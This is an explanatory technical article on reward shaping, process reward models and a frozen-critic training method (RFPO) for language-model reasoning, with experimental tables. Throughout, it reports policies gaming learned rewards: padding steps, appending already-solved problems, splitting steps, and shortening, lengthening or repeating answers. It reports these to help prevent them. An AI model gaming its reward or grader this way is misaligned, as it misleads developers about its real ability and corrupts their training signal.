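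Language-model training can break other conditions of the theorem. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee does not directly apply when the potential changes with the policy, as a critic's scores normally do. But Grześ cites earlier work in which changing potentials were safe under fairly mild conditions. *TACO* (2026), which uses such bonuses for training with tools, treats the theorem as support for the form of the bonus, not as a guarantee, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

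### Why adding up scores rewards padding

Rewarding each step with the score itself, instead of the change in score, can favour a failed solution over a correct one, as an earlier example showed. It also encourages padding. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.70, 0.95 and 1. Adding the outcome reward of 1 gives a total of 3.65. Another response consists of the good setup and nine restatements of it, with no answer. Each of its ten steps scores 0.70, so it totals 7.0. With potential-based bonuses, the restatements would earn nothing, and the padded response would total −0.50, compared with +0.50 for the correct solution.

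This problem is older than language models. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that is meant to ride a bicycle to a goal and gets an extra reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, it may learn to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that were not changes in a potential.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human step labels and used it to reward mathematical reasoning. They gave each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. In one wrong solution, the first three steps set out a plan and received credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. The other six carried out the plan badly and received between −0.17 and −1.24. A reward based on the final answer would have discouraged all nine. The policy learned to write the thinking steps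 without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once.

The remedy was to use the lowest score in the response, which padding can't raise. Steps up to the worst one receive that score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, the researchers used a softened version, which gave all nine steps in the example negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first error. Training with this version matched answer-checked training in about 30% as many training steps. Adding a 10% share of checked answers reduced exploitation further and produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. Some policies still exploited the minimum-based reward by learning to write responses with only one step or none.

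### DeepSeek's objections and later evidence

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training. The *DeepSeek-R1* report gives three objections to process reward models. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps. Second, intermediate steps are hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the policy inevitably learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found these models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding search, and warned that its own failures don't prove the approach unworkable.

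The first two objections matter less for a critic trained on outcomes, because it needs no step labels and can score any token, but the third applies in full. DeepSeek used a learned reward for helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because it found that using the reward for longer could lead the model to exploit it.

Later experiments support this concern. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rewards from a 14-billion-parameter process reward model. The policy learned to end its response with a problem it had already solved. The reward model then graded that problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

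Other exploits depended on how the formula counted steps. When the share of steps marked correct made up 40% of the reward, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. If one of a solution's four steps is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises it to 95%. When the formula instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

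In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained only on process rewards could earn rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, and that stylistic shortcuts accounted for about 43% of the gain in reward.

Learned rewards can sometimes work. When Rahman and colleagues used only the reward model's final verdict and enforced strict rules on the format of the response, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. The reward model wrote out its reasoning before each judgement. With a version that judged steps without doing so, the policy averaged only 44.1%. Part of the gain may also have come from the larger, 32-billion-parameter model that produced the reward model's training labels.

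### Training against a frozen critic

In *Unlocking the Critic*, published in September 2026, Li and colleagues use a critic trained on outcomes as the only reward. Their method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), works as follows:

1. Train a policy and a critic with ordinary PPO. The researchers ran 800 steps with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and checked the answers of 563,200 responses. They kept the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800.
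2. Freeze the critic and take its score at the last token of each response.
3. Correct the score for length, using 512 checked responses from the starting policy.
4. Turn the corrected score into pass or fail, with a pass mark that passes as many of the 512 responses as were correct, 53.5%.
5. Continue training the policy with these passes and fails as its rewards, without checking any answers.

For a response of length ℓ with a final score v, the reward is

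1 if v − b(ℓ) > 0.5215, and 0 otherwise

where b(ℓ) is the length correction. On the 512 responses, this rule agreed with the answer checker 93.4% of the time. The frozen critic also supplies the baseline, so each token's credit is the pass or fail minus the critic's score for the prefix.

Long responses were wrong more often, so they deserved lower scores on average. But the scores were also biased against length. Among correct responses alone, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that finished. To correct only the bias, the researchers measured the effect of length separately among correct and incorrect responses and subtracted the average of the two trends.

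Suppose a long correct solution scores 0.50 and a short wrong one scores 0.58 (these numbers are invented). Subtracting corrections of −0.10 and +0.10 changes the scores to 0.60 and 0.48, so the correct solution now passes and the wrong one fails.

The table compares the methods after 300 further steps. Both started from the same policy and made one update per batch of 1,024 responses. (In the group's other runs, 23 of 29 with several updates per batch became unstable, compared with 8 of 45 with one.)

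| Test | Starting policy | PPO with checked answers | RFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 22.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 70.0 |
| GPQA | 44.9 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Average | 40.0 | 41.8 | 41.1 |

RFPO came within 0.7 points of PPO, which Li and colleagues describe as on par. But PPO gained only 1.8 points over the starting policy, so any difference between the two methods was likely to be small. RFPO gained 1.1 points, and its score on AMC 2023 fell. The starting policy had already trained on checked answers for 700 steps, so the experiment tests whether a frozen critic can sustain a trained policy, not whether it can improve a weak one.

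### How the policy exploited the score

Without the length correction and the pass mark, the method failed. In an earlier experiment with a different policy and critic, the researchers used the raw score as the reward, and responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The critic's average overestimate of the success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70, while test accuracy fell by 17 points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230. The critic gave higher scores to short responses, and a policy can shorten a response much more easily than it can make it correct. A pass mark without the length correction only slowed the decline. Responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points.

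The researchers also tried the length correction without a pass mark, so that a higher score always meant a higher reward. They varied the strength of the correction, measured as the ratio of its spread among responses to the same problem to the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The last two columns give accuracy on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2% and PPO peaked at 25.0%.

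| Strength of the correction | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

With no correction, shorter responses received more reward, and the policy's responses became shorter. With the strongest correction, its responses grew until 97% reached the length limit. The average number of times a response stated its answer rose from 1.8 to 68, perhaps because repeating an answer adds length without changing the result.

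The peak of 29.2% suggests that the critic's score contains useful information that the pass mark doesn't. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, and each evaluation used 240 responses, so the lead over PPO's peak is about ten responses. But a second run with GRPO-style credit reached 28.3%, so the lead is less likely to be pure luck. Keeping the gain would require stopping training at the right time, and the researchers suggest repeated answers as a possible warning sign.

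Rewarding a response only for reaching a pass mark removes most of the incentive to inflate its score. Suppose padding raises a correct solution's score from 0.60 to 0.75. This adds 0.15 to the reward if the reward is the score itself, but nothing if the reward depends only on passing and both scores pass. Padding can still lift a wrong response from just below the mark to above it.

The successful RFPO runs show signs of this. At first, the share of responses that passed was 0.5 to 1.0 points above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap had grown to 4.5 to 5.4 points, while the true success rate on the training problems had risen only from about 52% to 53–54%. Most of the increase in reward therefore came from wrong answers that passed. The critic still ranked responses about as well as before, but the fixed pass mark had become too lenient. When the researchers checked a random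 half of the responses, the gap ended at 1.3 points.

### Rewarding unfinished responses

An answer check gives an unfinished response a reward of 0, even if it was about to succeed. A critic can instead reward it according to its predicted chance of success, so training can use shorter responses. Li and colleagues tested this by training with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left about half of RFPO's responses unfinished. They evaluated the policies with a limit of 12,288 tokens and averaged the results on AIME 2026 and AMC 2023 over the whole run.

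| Method and training limit | Average accuracy | GPU-hours for 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RFPO, 4,096 tokens | 47.6% | 264 |
| PPO, 4,096 tokens | 46.6% | 327 |
| PPO, 5,120 tokens | 48.3% | 388 |

RFPO did slightly better than PPO at the same response-length limit and took 19% less computing time, but PPO with longer responses was the most accurate. Each result comes from a single run. The shorter limit also required a new pass mark and a new length correction, and the researchers had to multiply the correction by 1.7 to remove the remaining bias.

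The method failed with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Only 0.7% of responses finished, and only 21% of the responses that scored above the original pass mark were correct. The critic had learned to predict success for responses that had enough tokens to finish, and these almost never did. When the researchers instead cut longer responses at 1,024 tokens and compared the critic's scores with the outcomes of the full responses, 88% of those above the mark were correct. But at 1,024 tokens the critic can barely distinguish attempts at the same problem, so the reward depends mostly on the problem and very little on what the policy writes.

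In a training run with this limit, the success rate within 1,024 tokens rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while accuracy with the full 12,288 tokens fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. This run used the raw score as its reward, so the bias towards short responses probably contributed to the drop in full-length accuracy.

### What the method saves

RFPO moves the answer checks to an earlier stage, when it prepares the critic. That stage takes 563,200 checks, while a 300-step PPO run with 1,024 responses per step takes about 307,000. A developer would have to reuse the critic for at least two such runs to save any checks.

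With the 5,120-token limit, a frozen critic reduced the time per step from 582 to 421 seconds, saving 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. Preparing the critic took about 939 GPU-hours, about as much as nine such runs would save, although the preparation also produced the starting policy.

All the experiments used 4-billion-parameter models from one family and trained only on mathematics. Preparing the critic also took about four passes over a set of roughly 17,000 problems. If the later training used the same set, as seems likely, the critic had already learned from graded attempts at most of those problems. A reward that needs no answer check would be most useful on problems without known answers, but nobody has yet tested RFPO on those.
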